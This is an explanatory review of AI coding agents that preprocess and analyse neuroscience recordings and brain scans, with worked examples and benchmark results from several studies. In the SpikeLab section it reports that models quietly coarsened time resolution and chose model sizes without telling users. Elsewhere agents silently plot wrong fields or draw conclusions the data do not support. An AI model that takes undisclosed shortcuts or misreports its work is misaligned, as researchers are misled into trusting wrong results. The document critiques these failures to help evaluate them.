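# Safety and reliability of AI agents that automate neuroscience data analysis

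## From a neural recording to data ready for analysis

An AI agent that automates neuroscience data analysis is a language model that reads a laboratory's files, writes code, runs it and acts on the results over many steps. Researchers give such agents a recording of brain activity and ask for a reorganised dataset or a finished analysis, work that used to take a person days or weeks per dataset. The safety question is whether the output is right, and whether anyone would notice if it were wrong. A script that runs to the end on the wrong half of the data is much harder to spot than one that crashes.

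Much of this work is converting datasets from the form in which a lab released them into the form an analysis needs. Zhang and Branson (2026) write in *Neurodata Without Boredom* that the demand for conversion comes from theorists, who reanalyse published recordings to test ideas the original researchers never considered, and from groups training large models of brain activity, who need recordings from many labs in a common form.

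### Electrodes and microscopes

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long. An electrode close to a neuron picks up each spike as a small, brief change in voltage. Many mouse laboratories use the Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon needle with 384 recording channels. The ten labs in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* chose it partly for that number of channels. In *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making*, each channel took 30,000 readings per second. At that rate, an hour of recording from all 384 channels produces about 41 billion numbers.

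Spike sorting software, commonly Kilosort, groups spikes with similar shapes into units, each a set of spikes that the software attributes to one neuron. It compares shapes because one channel picks up several neurons and one neuron shows up on several channels. The voltage needs cleaning before sorting. *Power Pixels* (Meijer and Battaglia, 2026) describes a pipeline for Neuropixels data that filters out signals below 300 Hz, corrects for the tens of microseconds between readings of different channel groups, removes dead channels and subtracts electrical noise that channels share. Users can choose among three methods for subtracting the noise, so they are already making choices about the analysis before any units have been identified.

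Sorters also find too many units. Most are noise or mixtures of several neurons ("multi-unit activity"), as Meijer and Battaglia warn, and quality control has to weed them out. Their pipeline includes three tests from the International Brain Laboratory (IBL), a collaboration of neuroscience labs in Europe and the United States:

- A neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike. If too many spikes in a unit follow each other within a few milliseconds, the unit probably contains more than one neuron.
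- If the distribution of spike sizes stops abruptly at the small end, the detector has probably missed the weaker spikes.
- The median spike must exceed 50 microvolts.

A unit scores 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 according to how many tests it passes, and the researcher decides which scores are good enough.

That decision can remove most of the data. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, started with 621,733 units from 699 probe insertions and kept 75,708 well-isolated neurons, about 12%. *Tracking neurons across days with high-density probes* reports keeping about 25% of units on average, using a different set of measures. The recordings also differ, so the choice of measures may not explain the whole difference. The abstract of the brain-wide map gives the larger figure as a number of neurons, but the main text explains that it includes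 multi-unit activity. Anyone who checks a converted dataset against "the number of neurons in the paper" has to know which number to use.

Calcium imaging measures light instead of voltage. The neurons contain a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell spikes, and a two-photon microscope films them. Software such as Suite2p then corrects the film for movement, outlines each cell and measures the brightness inside the outline in every frame. The result is a fluorescence trace for each cell.

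Raw brightness says little by itself, because some cells are simply dimmer than others. Analysts therefore usually work with dF/F, the change relative to the cell's own baseline:

dF/F = (F − F₀) / F₀

where F is the brightness now and F₀ is the baseline. A cell that rises from 200 to 250 has a dF/F of 0.25. The glow also fades much more slowly than the spike that caused it, which smears activity over time. Deconvolution is a calculation that tries to undo the smearing and estimate when, and how strongly, the cell was active. Deconvolved traces look like spike data, but their values are in arbitrary units and are not counts of spikes. A release may contain raw brightness, dF/F and deconvolved traces side by side, and an analysis has to start from one of them.

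Two-photon imaging gives fine spatial detail and wide coverage of the upper cortex, but it is too slow to reveal neural firing and poorly suited to deep structures, as *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* explains. One imaging dataset that Zhang and Branson used holds about 4.1 million detected cells over 89 sessions, or some 46,000 per session, compared with an average of 108 well-isolated neurons per probe in the brain-wide map. But the microscopes used for another of their datasets captured only about 31 or 11 frames per second.

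### Sessions, trials and clocks

Neuroscientists arrange recordings in a hierarchy. The subject is the animal, a session is one continuous recording from that animal, and a trial is one repetition of the task within a session. In the task used for the brain-wide map, a pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse has 60 seconds to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. The mouse receives water for a correct turn and hears a burst of noise, followed by a two-second pause, after a wrong one. Sessions averaged 645 trials. Different sessions generally record different neurons, so unit 12 in one session is usually not the same neuron as unit 12 in another.

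Some experiments have no trials. Zhang and Branson include one such dataset, from developing mice, which the original lab organised only by session. To fit it into a trial-based format, the analyst has to choose where to divide each session.

Researchers record behaviour with separate instruments. Meshulam and colleagues used three video cameras and a sensor on the wheel. They used their own scripts and DeepLabCut, a program that tracks body parts in video, to extract wheel velocity, whisker movement, lick timing and body part positions.

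These instruments do not share a clock. Each probe keeps its own time, and so does the box that logs licks and camera frames. Suppose a probe's clock gains 50 microseconds every second. After an hour it is 180 milliseconds ahead, which is longer than many of the brain responses that a neuroscientist would want to measure. The remedy that Meijer and Battaglia describe is a regular pulse from a master clock, recorded by every device. The software then finds the two pulses on either side of a spike and interpolates between them:

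t = T₁ + (T₂ − T₁) × (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

Here p is the probe's time for the spike, p₁ and p₂ are the probe's times for the two pulses, and T₁ and T₂ are the master clock's times for the same pulses. Half an hour into the recording, the fast probe's clock is 90 milliseconds ahead. It stamps a spike at 1,800.590 seconds, and the formula corrects the time to 1,800.500.

### One session, from files to decoder

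In a hypothetical session, a mouse performs 520 trials of the wheel task in an hour, with one probe in its brain.

The first step is to load the sorted spikes, a table of trials and a trace of the wheel's position. The spikes are stored in two lists of equal length, one with the time of each spike and one with the number of the unit that fired it. This step requires choosing which files to use, since a release often contains raw and processed versions of the same signal, and sometimes several recordings that belong together.

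The next step is to decide which units and trials to keep. Of 900 units, 110 pass quality control. Meshulam and colleagues excluded trials from their own data if the mouse first moved the wheel less than 80 milliseconds or more than 2 seconds after the pattern appeared. Applying the same rule here removes 120 of the 520 trials, leaving 400. But a rule that suited the original study may not suit the new one. A researcher who wants to study impulsive responses, for example, would need the fast trials that this rule removes.

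Once every signal is on one clock, the analyst has to align the trials by choosing an event as time zero. On trial 37, the pattern appears at 412.300 seconds, a unit fires at 412.447 and the wheel moves at 412.520. The spike comes 147 milliseconds after the pattern and 73 milliseconds before the movement. It looks like a response to something seen if time zero is the pattern, and like preparation for a movement if time zero is the movement, so the event has to match the question. The analyst also chooses the window around the event, here from half a second before the pattern to a second and a half after.

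Binning cuts that window into equal slices and counts the spikes in each. *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, which uses IBL recordings, divides 2-second trials into 10-millisecond bins, giving 200 bins per trial. The same choice here turns each trial into a grid of 110 units by 200 bins. The analyst has to choose the bin width. A unit that fires five times a second leaves 19 of every 20 10-millisecond bins empty, so the counts are noisy. Half-second bins would give smoother counts but hide the order of events within a trial. Wheel speed has to be averaged or interpolated onto the same grid. Imaging data already come in frames, and at 11 frames per second most 10-millisecond bins would contain no measurement.

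Labelling assigns each trial the value that the analysis will try to predict, in this case whether the mouse chose left or right. The trial table stores choices as numbers, so somebody has to establish which number means left. If the analysis uses categories for a continuous quantity such as wheel speed, somebody also has to decide what separates "slow" from "fast" and whether to use the same limits for every session.

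Decoding is the last step. A decoder is a model trained to predict behaviour or task variables from neural activity. A linear decoder multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁₀x₁₁₀ + b

Here x₁ is the activity of the first unit, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means "right" and a negative one means "left". Training adjusts the weights to fit the predictions to the known choices as closely as possible. The analyst has to decide what to predict, which stretch of time to predict it from, and which trials to hold back for testing.

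Because the number and identity of the neurons change from session to session, Zhang and Branson's decoder first reduces each session's neural activity to ten numbers, using weights specific to that session. A linear classifier shared across all sessions then combines those numbers with context about the task. They kept the decoder simple because its purpose was to test converted data.

To test the decoder on the invented session, the analyst trains it on 280 of the 400 trials and holds back 120. This mouse favours the left, and the held-back trials contain 90 left choices and 30 right ones. A useless decoder that always predicts "left" is correct 75% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the share of correct predictions in each class. The useless decoder gets 100% of the left trials and none of the right ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is the chance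 level for two classes (for five classes it is 20%). A decoder that gets 63 of the 90 left trials (70%) and 24 of the 30 right trials (80%) has a balanced accuracy of 75%, even though its plain accuracy, 72.5%, is lower than that of the useless one.

A decoder's accuracy can be modest even when experts prepare the data. On an IBL dataset that Zhang and Branson converted by hand, the decoder predicted the mouse's choice with a balanced accuracy of about 61%.

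### What a common format leaves open

Much of this would be easier if every lab stored its recordings in the same way, and the field has worked toward that for years. The main standard for recordings of neural activity is Neurodata Without Borders (NWB). *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science* (Rübel, Tritt and colleagues, 2022) describes how one NWB file can hold raw voltage and sorted spike times, microscope video and fluorescence traces, and information about the experiment. Labs can publish these files on DANDI, a public archive that hosts datasets of many terabytes for free.

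Converting data to NWB is a separate task. NeuroConv, a free Python library, reads 47 source formats and writes NWB, often with about five lines of code per format. Mayorquin, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe its limits in *NeuroConv*: many labs keep data in home-made MATLAB or spreadsheet layouts that change from year to year, and acquisition systems often fail to record details of the animal, the experimental conditions or the calibration. A person has to fill these gaps by hand.

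Even a complete and valid NWB file can be ambiguous. The standard provides a table for trials, but the lab names most of the columns that describe what happened in each one. Zhang and Branson cite names such as `trial_instruction` and `trial_outcome`. A hypothetical column called `response_time` could start at the appearance of the pattern or at a later signal to respond, and it could end at the first movement or at the completed turn. All four versions would pass a format check, and the definition the lab used might appear only in its analysis code or in the methods section of the paper.

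The Transmitter's *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together* (2026) makes the same complaint about the field as a whole. It is an opinion essay by the founder of a company that develops data-management tools, so he has an interest in the diagnosis, but his example is a good one. When researchers record from inside a cell with a glass pipette, a small voltage arises where two solutions meet and shifts the measurement by 10 to 15 millivolts. Some labs correct for this shift and others do not, and many never report whether they did. Two files can therefore follow the same standard exactly but contain voltages from the same cell measured relative to different zero points.

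Large organisations avoid part of the problem by providing their own access software. The Allen Institute in Seattle offers the AllenSDK, and the IBL offers ONE, the Open Neurophysiology Environment. Both let a user request a session by its identifier and load tables that specialists have already curated. However, users must learn another system, and Zhang and Branson consider these interfaces far from trivial for outsiders.

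### What a coding agent does

A general-purpose coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex works through these steps much as a newcomer to the lab would. It opens files, reads the paper and the published code, writes a script, runs it, and revises it based on the output or error message. The language model chooses each action, and the surrounding program carries it out. The loop continues until the model treats the task as finished or reaches a limit.

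Zhang and Branson gave each agent the raw data, the paper, the original analysis code and an extract of the methods, and asked for a script to convert the data to a prescribed format. Their main instructions told the agent to keep notes, and to convert a small sample and train the decoder on it before processing the rest. With those instructions, a typical Claude Code run took about 180 steps and 56 minutes, and a typical Codex run took about 340 steps and 62 minutes. The agent made every decision in the invented session above, usually with no one watching, and got some of them wrong.

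## Where agents already process neural data

Developers have built agents for almost every step of that invented session, from finding a dataset to training the decoder. The systems differ most in how many decisions they leave to a person. They range from assistants that help a researcher explore an unfamiliar dataset to agents that go from raw files to a finished result alone. Most published tests come from the teams that built the systems.

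### Assistants for exploring a dataset

The DANDI archive holds more than 400 datasets in the NWB format, and anyone new to a dataset has to work out what it contains. *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive* (Magland, Ly and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools for this. One, Dandiset Explorer, is a chat assistant. A user asks about a dataset in plain English, and the language model can look up its description, list its files and request a summary of any file, with instructions for reading each object inside. The model then writes Python code, runs it in an isolated environment and shows the user the resulting text or plots.

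The second tool turns such a conversation into a notebook, a document that combines explanations with code the reader can run. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 explores the dataset one step at a time, pausing after each step so that the person supervising can type "proceed" or correct it. A different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then writes the notebook from the record of the conversation, runs it and revises it until it produces no errors. Each notebook cost $1.15 on average. The developers split the work this way because Claude, when it did the exploring, tended to overanalyse the data and draw conclusions the data did not support.

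Magland and colleagues tried the notebook generator on 12 recently published datasets, and the supervisor had to intervene on eight. Some interventions addressed slow code or unhelpful plots, but others addressed mistakes that would have misled readers. In a dataset on breathing, the assistant plotted the field for inhalation times, which contained only ones because the lab had stored the real times in the accompanying timestamps. In another dataset, it plotted spikes so regular that the supervisor concluded something was wrong and told it to drop the analysis. In two imaging datasets, the cell outlines did not line up with the image behind them, and the supervisor doubted that the assistant would ever manage to align them. Code that plots the wrong field raises no error, so it did not trigger the automatic repair loop.

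Thirteen people who were not authors then reviewed the finished notebooks. Four were specialists in data science and neurophysiology, and the other nine had varying experience with NWB and DANDI. They mostly rated the notebooks "moderately helpful" or "very helpful". Only one notebook received any "not helpful" ratings, though another received no reviews. The reviewers generally said they could now access the data and that the notebooks agreed with what they saw in Neurosift, a separate viewer for the same files.

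That was a light test of accuracy. Each reviewer covered 5 to 10 notebooks in an hour, or 6 to 12 minutes per notebook, and the questionnaire asked them only to "briefly explore" the data in the viewer. A reviewer would notice a black image in that time but could easily miss a wrong unit of time. A supervisor had also corrected the exploration before the reviewers saw the notebooks, so their ratings apply to the combined work of the assistant and a knowledgeable person. Magland and colleagues present the notebooks as tutorials, not as a source of new findings. They also warn that the assistant typically inspects a single file, so it can miss experimental conditions that appear only in other files.

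### Agents confined to approved methods

SpikeLab goes further, since it produces the analysis itself, but it restricts how. van der Molen, Cheney and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of California, Santa Cruz, describe it in *SpikeLab*. A researcher types a request, and a language model writes the code using a library of functions for spike data that experts have vetted. A file of written instructions sets the limits:

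- The model must use the library for every neuroscience computation and may not write its own version.
- It may not shorten the recording, skip units or coarsen the time resolution to save computing time. If a calculation is too heavy, it has to warn the user and propose alternatives.
- When a request is ambiguous, it must ask.
- It may change files only in the user's analysis folder, and it must keep a log of methods, findings and open questions.

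These instructions are plain text that the model reads at the start. They work only as far as the model follows them.

In March 2026 the developers compared three set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the SpikeLab library, Sonnet without it, and Claude Opus 4.6 without it. Opus was then Anthropic's most powerful model, and Sonnet was a cheaper one. Each set-up worked through the same four tasks on IBL recordings three times, for nine runs in total.

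| Task | Opus alone | Sonnet alone | Sonnet with SpikeLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the recording with the most good units in auditory cortex | Found it (208 units) in all three runs | Chose another recording (69 units) in all three runs | Found it in all three runs |
| Measure which units fire together, separately for "cue" and "no-cue" periods | Never asked what "no-cue" meant | Never asked, and used different designs in different runs | Asked in all three runs |
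| Measure how closely each unit follows the rest of the population | Used a different formula in each run | Used one established method, without later refinements | Gave identical values in all three runs |
| Fit a model of hidden states to the activity | Coarsened the time resolution in one run | Coarsened it in two runs | Kept the full resolution in all three runs |

Sonnet failed the first task because it always searched by the tags attached to each session, and the tags for the best recording were incomplete. The IBL's software can also search by the path of each probe through the brain. Opus happened to use that method, but Sonnet never switched to it. A researcher relying on Sonnet would have received a good plot made from only a third of the available units.

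The second task was ambiguous on purpose. "No-cue" could mean the gaps between trials, trials with a blank stimulus, or the time before and after the whole task, and each gives a different experiment. The task also called for comparing the real data with ten shuffled copies, to see whether two units fire together more than their firing rates alone would produce. The usual measure is a z-score:

z = (observed value − mean of the shuffled values) / standard deviation of the shuffled values

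This fails for units that fire rarely. If the shuffled values for one pair average 0.010 with a standard deviation of only 0.0001, and the observed value is 0.060, the z-score is 500. That looks like overwhelming evidence but mostly reflects the tiny standard deviation. Sonnet got z-scores above 500 and capped them at an arbitrary limit that changed from run to run. SpikeLab marks such pairs as missing.

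van der Molen and colleagues also fault the way both unassisted models shuffled the data. The models joined the cue periods end to end and slid each unit's spikes along the result, which wipes out differences between trials, such as a unit firing more when the animal makes an error. SpikeLab's method keeps both the number of spikes from each unit and the number in each time bin. Whether the simpler shuffle deserves to be called a bug is debatable. The request only mentioned correcting for firing rates, and the developers concede that sliding the spikes preserves each unit's average rate.

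On the third task, Opus produced a z-score in one run, a ratio in another and a rate in spikes per second in the last, so the results were not comparable. With SpikeLab, the median coupling was 0.066 every time because every run called the same function with the same settings. This makes the result reproducible, but its correctness depends on whether the experts put the right function in the library.

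The shortcuts in the fourth task were easy to miss. One Opus run merged 50-millisecond bins into 100-millisecond ones and then kept every third, leaving one measurement every 300 milliseconds. Two Sonnet runs kept only every second or every fourth bin. In four of the six unassisted runs, the model also chose the largest or nearly the largest number of hidden states it had tried, without checking whether more would fit better. The models did not report these choices to the user.

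The developers graded every run on 14 issues and judged the SpikeLab runs correct and reproducible on all four tasks. Those runs cost an average of $0.69, compared with $0.56 for Sonnet alone and $1.95 for Opus. The grading tested scientific method, not just whether the code ran, but the developers wrote the library, the tasks and the scorecard. Some of the 14 issues closely follow SpikeLab's rules. For example, the developers credit the assisted model with keeping an analysis log "unprompted", although the SpikeLab instructions require one.

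A bigger gap is that no run gave Sonnet the written rules without the library. An instruction to ask when unsure is easy to add, and it alone might explain the whole difference in how the models handled "no-cue". The benchmark also covers only one recording dataset and one family of models. Still, the most damaging results do not depend on who did the grading. These are the count of 69 units against 208, and the three incompatible measures of the same thing from three runs of the same model.

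### Agents that run whole workflows

*Spike sorting AI agent* (Lin, Marin-Llobet and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpikeAgent, which handles spike sorting from the raw voltage to the final choice of units. A user can supervise each step or let it run without asking for approval. SpikeAgent writes code around existing sorting software, then takes over curation, where a person normally judges whether each candidate unit is real. A model that can read images receives a picture of the unit's spike shape, written criteria, and examples of good and noisy units. Several copies of the model each give a score and a reason, then vote.

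In the first of two tests, the developers gave 13 language models 100 attempts each at the seven steps of the workflow, and another language model read the conversations to judge how far each attempt got. To keep the test short, the developers had the agents load sorting results saved beforehand. A perfect score therefore means that the chain of code ran to the end, but the test didn't measure the quality of the units.

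The second test comes closer to measuring correctness, because it compared the keep-or-reject decisions with a consensus of human experts. Using only pictures of spike shapes, GPT-4o agreed with the consensus on 89.5% of units from a flexible probe and 82.3% of units from a Neuropixels probe. Pairs of human experts agreed 77.8% to 83.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that SpikeAgent is both more consistent and faster than human curation.

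The evidence is too thin for that. The recordings were one or two minutes long and came from two mice. Nobody knew which candidates were single neurons, so the test could measure only agreement with people, who themselves disagree on one unit in five. Agreement ranged from 38.6% to 92.3% depending on the model and type of input, and more information did not always help. When GPT-4o also received the intervals between spikes and measures of signal quality, its agreement on the Neuropixels units fell from 82.3% to 69.2%. A lab without its own expert labels would not know whether it had picked a good combination of model and input. The models are also two years old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

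*NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that begins its work after sorting. The user supplies data and a description of what to predict. One agent plans the analysis and ranks nine models that other groups have trained on neural data. A second writes the code, a third diagnoses weak results and orders either a repair or a new plan, and a fourth writes the report. The search stops once the prediction score beats a threshold. Unless the user sets one, the threshold is the score that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex reaches when it works alone on the same data.

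Liu and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets, with eight runs on each. Two consist of EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp:

- On recordings from 88 people with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or neither, NS-Copilot scored 57.2% and Codex 51.0%. The measure was macro F1, which weighs missed cases against false alarms in each group and averages the groups.
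- On recordings from 149 people with or without Parkinson's disease, its balanced accuracy was 71.3%, against 65.5% for Codex.
- For predicting whether a mouse would lick left or right, from 79 units over 256 trials, it reached 74.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone reached 74.0%, so the two were practically level.

Part of the system's advantage comes from keeping its best attempt. In an experiment on the dementia data, two extra rounds of diagnosis and repair improved 20 of 48 runs, worsened another 20, and hardly changed the average. But the system returns the best of its three rounds, which raised the average by 3.8 points. Part of a gain from picking the best result can be luck, so Liu and colleagues ran a separate check in which they chose the model in advance and scored it on held-out data. The pre-trained models still beat hand-built features by 13.3 points on the dementia data and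 6.8 points on the mouse data, but by only 0.7 points on the Parkinson's disease data.

All of these are prediction scores, and none compares the agent's processing steps with an expert's. The developers also report that 300 of 325 attempts to run code succeeded (92.3%), excluding scripts that timed out. They describe the 25 failures as explicit errors "rather than as silently incorrect results", but they counted only failures of the code, so a silent mistake would have been counted as a success. They list an agent that checks whether labels line up with the recordings as future work.

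A prediction score can reveal some silent mistakes. If a script scrambles the labels, the score falls towards chance and somebody investigates. But the score can't reveal mistakes that raise it. For example, if a script cuts each person's EEG into short segments and puts segments from the same person into both the training and the test data, the decoder can learn to recognise the person instead of the disease. The score then rises, and a system that stops when its score beats a threshold would stop without correcting the mistake.

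### Brain imaging

Brain scans need as much preparation as spikes do. Software has to remove the skull from the image, correct for head movement and align each brain with a standard template. NeuroAgent, which Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *NeuroAgent*, automates this for several kinds of MRI and for PET, which tracks a radioactive tracer. It works in a loop:

1. Generate: an agent writes a script that calls established programs such as FreeSurfer.
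2. Execute: the system runs the script. If it crashes, the agent receives the error message and tries again.
3. Validate: the system checks that the output folder contains the expected files in the expected structure. If it does not, the agent has to rewrite the script.

Zhong and colleagues report "84.8% end-to-end preprocessing step correctness" with Qwen3.5-27B, the best language model they tried, meaning that 28 of 33 generated scripts passed five checks. Each script had to be valid Python, call the right program, read from a real input path, write to the right place and meet the constraints of its step, such as naming rules. None of the checks compares the processed scan with one that an expert prepared, so a script could pass all five and still align the scan badly.

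The developers did have reference answers for a later stage, in which the agent builds a table of each person's processed scans by date, so the results for that stage measure correctness. Even with the best models, only four of eight cases matched the reference in full. Zhong and colleagues say their tests are too small to establish general robustness.

They also ran the system on real scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large American study. The agent reproduced the well-known thinning of the cortex in Alzheimer's disease, and classifiers trained on its output separated 470 patients from 1,000 healthy people well. These results rule out gross failure but little else, because an effect that strong can still appear in poorly processed data, and the team did not compare the agent's output with that of a conventional pipeline.

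In *NeuroPilot*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill describe an agent that sorts raw scans into a standard layout, picks a processing pipeline to suit the type of scan and the subjects' age, and flags bad results. A person must approve consequential steps such as deleting data, launching large jobs or excluding a subject.

The headline result for infants is a completion rate of 97.3%, counting only inputs that had already passed quality control. Completion is one of two things a user needs:

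share of inputs with a correct result = share that finish × share of finished results that are correct

The team submitted 224 sessions of infant data for an analysis of the brain's wiring, which produces a table of the connections between 90 regions. Every session yielded a table, so the first factor was 100%, but Chen and colleagues judged only 204 of the tables (91%) usable. In some sessions from one scanner, the software had misaligned the scan of the nerve fibres with the scan of the anatomy, and the automatic checks on the finished tables did not catch it. The software can still trace fibres and fill in the table when the map of brain regions is in the wrong place, and all 224 tables passed the check for basic mathematical validity.

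Quality control is therefore the more interesting half of NeuroPilot. The team used its quality-control agent to screen 4,122 ADNI subjects. The agent looks for problems at five stages, from the raw image to the reconstructed surface of the brain, and mostly grades each subject against others in the same study. For holes in the outline of the brain, for instance, it uses a modified z-score:

0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

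Here x is the subject's number of holes, and MAD is the median distance of all subjects from the median. If the median is 10 and the MAD is 2, a subject with 30 holes scores 6.7 and stands out. But if the same fault gave every subject 20 extra holes, the median would rise to 30, and a subject with 30 holes would score zero. To help catch such faults, the developers added some absolute limits.

The developers tested the agent more seriously than most. They deliberately damaged 400 scans or processed images and left 100 intact. Depending on the stage, the agent caught 81% to 97% of the mild faults and 90% to 99% of the severe ones, and it raised no false alarms. On 50 real cases, it agreed with a human expert 80% to 90% of the time. Where the agent had rejected a result that the expert had passed, three other experts sided with the agent. This is direct evidence that it can tell good processing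 from bad. However, the damage came from a list of 15 faults, and the developers had a detection method in mind for each. The list did not include the misalignment found in the infant scans.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a similar system, NEXUS, in *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist*. They tested it on data from 200 people in a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 200 in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). It predicted diagnoses better than fixed pipelines did, but its quality control agreed only moderately with human judgments.

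### Use in working laboratories

NeuroPilot comes closest to documented routine use, though by the group that built it. Its developers have applied it to samples from 17 studies, which have more than 123,000 participants in total, and checked 48,293 completed scans of brain activity from three of those studies. They say that work that used to take two to three months, including staff training, now takes a week.

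The SpikeLab team has also used its own tool for research, analysing recordings from a human brain organoid (a small cluster of neurons grown in a dish) at five concentrations of the sedative diazepam. Without writing any code by hand, they found that higher concentrations brought more frequent but shorter bursts of activity. The team had built the library, and the recordings came from one member's earlier work, so these users knew both unusually well and were better placed than most to notice an odd result.

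Other laboratories can obtain such tools. Scripps AI Enablement's *Sort spikes from a Neuropixels recording end-to-end* describes how to have an agent do the sorting with ready-made instructions. It notes that no peer-reviewed comparison of those instructions with a hand-tuned script is known, and cites the SpikeAgent preprint as the closest thing to one. The same site lists *Neurosift Tools MCP*, beta software from Magland that lets a coding agent inspect DANDI datasets and write analyses of them. Neither entry reports how many labs use these tools or how often the results are wrong.

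A lab can also hand its data to an agent without any of this, by opening Claude Code or Codex and describing the job. We don't know how common that is in neuroscience, but there is much better evidence on how well it works, because Zhang and Branson compared such agents' output with conversions written by experts.

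## What counts as a mistake, and how often agents make one

An agent's conversion can differ from an expert's without being wrong. One analyst counts spikes in 10-millisecond bins and another in 20-millisecond bins, and both may have good reasons. Measuring how often agents make mistakes therefore requires a way to tell a mistake from a choice that a competent person could also have made. Zhang and Branson devised a grading scale for this and applied it to 1,236 decisions by agents. Their October 2026 revision of the study adds newer models.

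An analysis that runs without an error is not necessarily correct, and the instructions for classifying errors in *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, warn against assuming that it is.

### Eight datasets and 48 runs

Zhang and Branson chose eight recent datasets of recordings from large populations of neurons in mice, all released with their analysis code. Two come from the Allen Institute and the IBL. For each dataset, they wrote their own conversion as a reference solution and recorded each decision they made, the code that implemented it, and the reason for it.

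Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, then each attempted the same job three times on each dataset, for 48 runs in total. Each agent had the data, paper and code described earlier, a graphics processor and a limit of 24 hours. The instructions specified which variables the decoder should predict, which event counted as time zero, how long a window to use around it, and how to divide continuous quantities into categories. The agent had to work out which files and fields held the right data, which units and trials to keep, and how to process and align the signals.

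In early tests, the agents often guessed what a field meant from its name and skipped basic checks, such as whether the number of trials matched the paper. Zhang and Branson responded by writing a prompt of about 5,400 words that sets out 14 steps, including a comparison of the paper, code and data before any conversion and two rounds of self-review afterwards. The results below are for agents given this prompt, which is more help than many researchers would think to give.

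### The five grades

The researchers broke each conversion down into small questions, such as which trials the agent kept and how it processed the neural data. They gave each answer one of five grades:

- "Match" means the same decision as the reference solution.
- "Better" means an improvement on the reference solution.
- "Ok" means a valid decision that is not fully ideal.
- "Concerning" means a decision that is not strictly wrong but could make the data worse or less robust.
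- "Incorrect" means an error.

The study counts "incorrect" and "concerning" as mistakes and the other three as acceptable.

In the invented session from earlier, the expert might correct the wheel's clock and average its speed within each 10-millisecond bin. An agent that does the same gets a "match". One that corrects the clock but interpolates the speed at the middle of each bin might get an "ok". If that agent also notices that the sensor came loose for a minute, and marks that minute as missing, it has done better than the expert. Using the last reading in each bin, noise included, is concerning. An agent that ignores the difference between the clocks is wrong, because the wheel and the spikes are 180 milliseconds apart by the end of the hour.

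The difficult distinction is between "ok" and "concerning", because the person grading the decision has to guess what the data will be used for. Taking the last reading is harmless if the sensor is precise and the next analysis only needs to know whether the mouse was moving. It is much worse if the analysis needs the exact moment when a movement began.

Both researchers graded every decision independently. They saw the six answers to each question in random order, without knowing which agent had produced them. Alongside each answer they saw the reference solution, which was their own team's work, and this may have made them favour decisions that resembled it. The "better" grade partly protects against this bias.

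The two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.607. When the five grades are reduced to "acceptable" and "mistake", the graders agreed on 90% of decisions. But because most decisions were acceptable, they would have agreed on about 78% even if each had flagged mistakes at random at the same rate.

Zhang flagged 159 decisions as mistakes. Based on the published percentages, Branson flagged about 95 of the same ones, plus about 59 that Zhang had accepted. Each thought roughly one decision in eight was a mistake, but they agreed on fewer than half of the decisions that either flagged, so the overall rate is more trustworthy than the verdict on any single decision.

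Zhang graded 618 decisions by each agent and found 94 mistakes by Claude Code (15%) and 65 by Codex (11%). The rest of the study uses these grades as its standard. A run had about 26 graded decisions and, on average, 3.3 mistakes. A run succeeded under the human grading only if every decision was at least "ok", leaving aside the efficiency of the code, and Zhang and Branson report that this rarely happened.

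### What the automatic checks found

The researchers also tested the finished datasets automatically, without looking at the decisions behind them. These outcome checks cover three things:

- The files must exist in the right format, with the expected variables and the expected number of categories for each.
- The number of subjects must equal the reference exactly. The numbers of sessions, trials and neurons, and the median number of time bins per trial, must be within 10% of it.
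- A decoder trained on the agent's data must do about as well as one trained on the reference data.

To set the bar for the decoder, the researchers trained it on the reference data 20 times, each time dividing the trials differently between training and testing. This gives a mean accuracy μ and a standard deviation σ for each variable. The agent's version passes if

accuracy ≥ μ − 4.5σ

For the median variable, that is 96.8% of the reference accuracy. For example, if the reference decoder predicts a mouse's choices with a balanced accuracy of 61.4%, a threshold at that level would be about 59.4%.

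All 48 runs produced a dataset in the prescribed format and trained the decoder on it, but only 11 passed every outcome check (5 of 24 for Claude Code and 6 of 24 for Codex). This count is separate from the human-graded one, and a run can succeed on one measure and fail on the other.

The table shows how many of the three runs passed every outcome check on each dataset. The last two columns are for newer models, which worked from a revised prompt.

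| Dataset | How the data are stored | Variables to decode | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, visual task | NWB, with AllenSDK | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBL, wheel task | IBL files, with ONE | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Licking left or right from memory | NWB | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Virtual reality with rewards, hippocampus | NWB | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
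| Exploring enclosures, hippocampus | Lab's own format | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Developing mice | Lab's own format | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Licking left or right in two contexts | Lab's own format | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Virtual corridors, visual cortex | Lab's own format | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 24) | | | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

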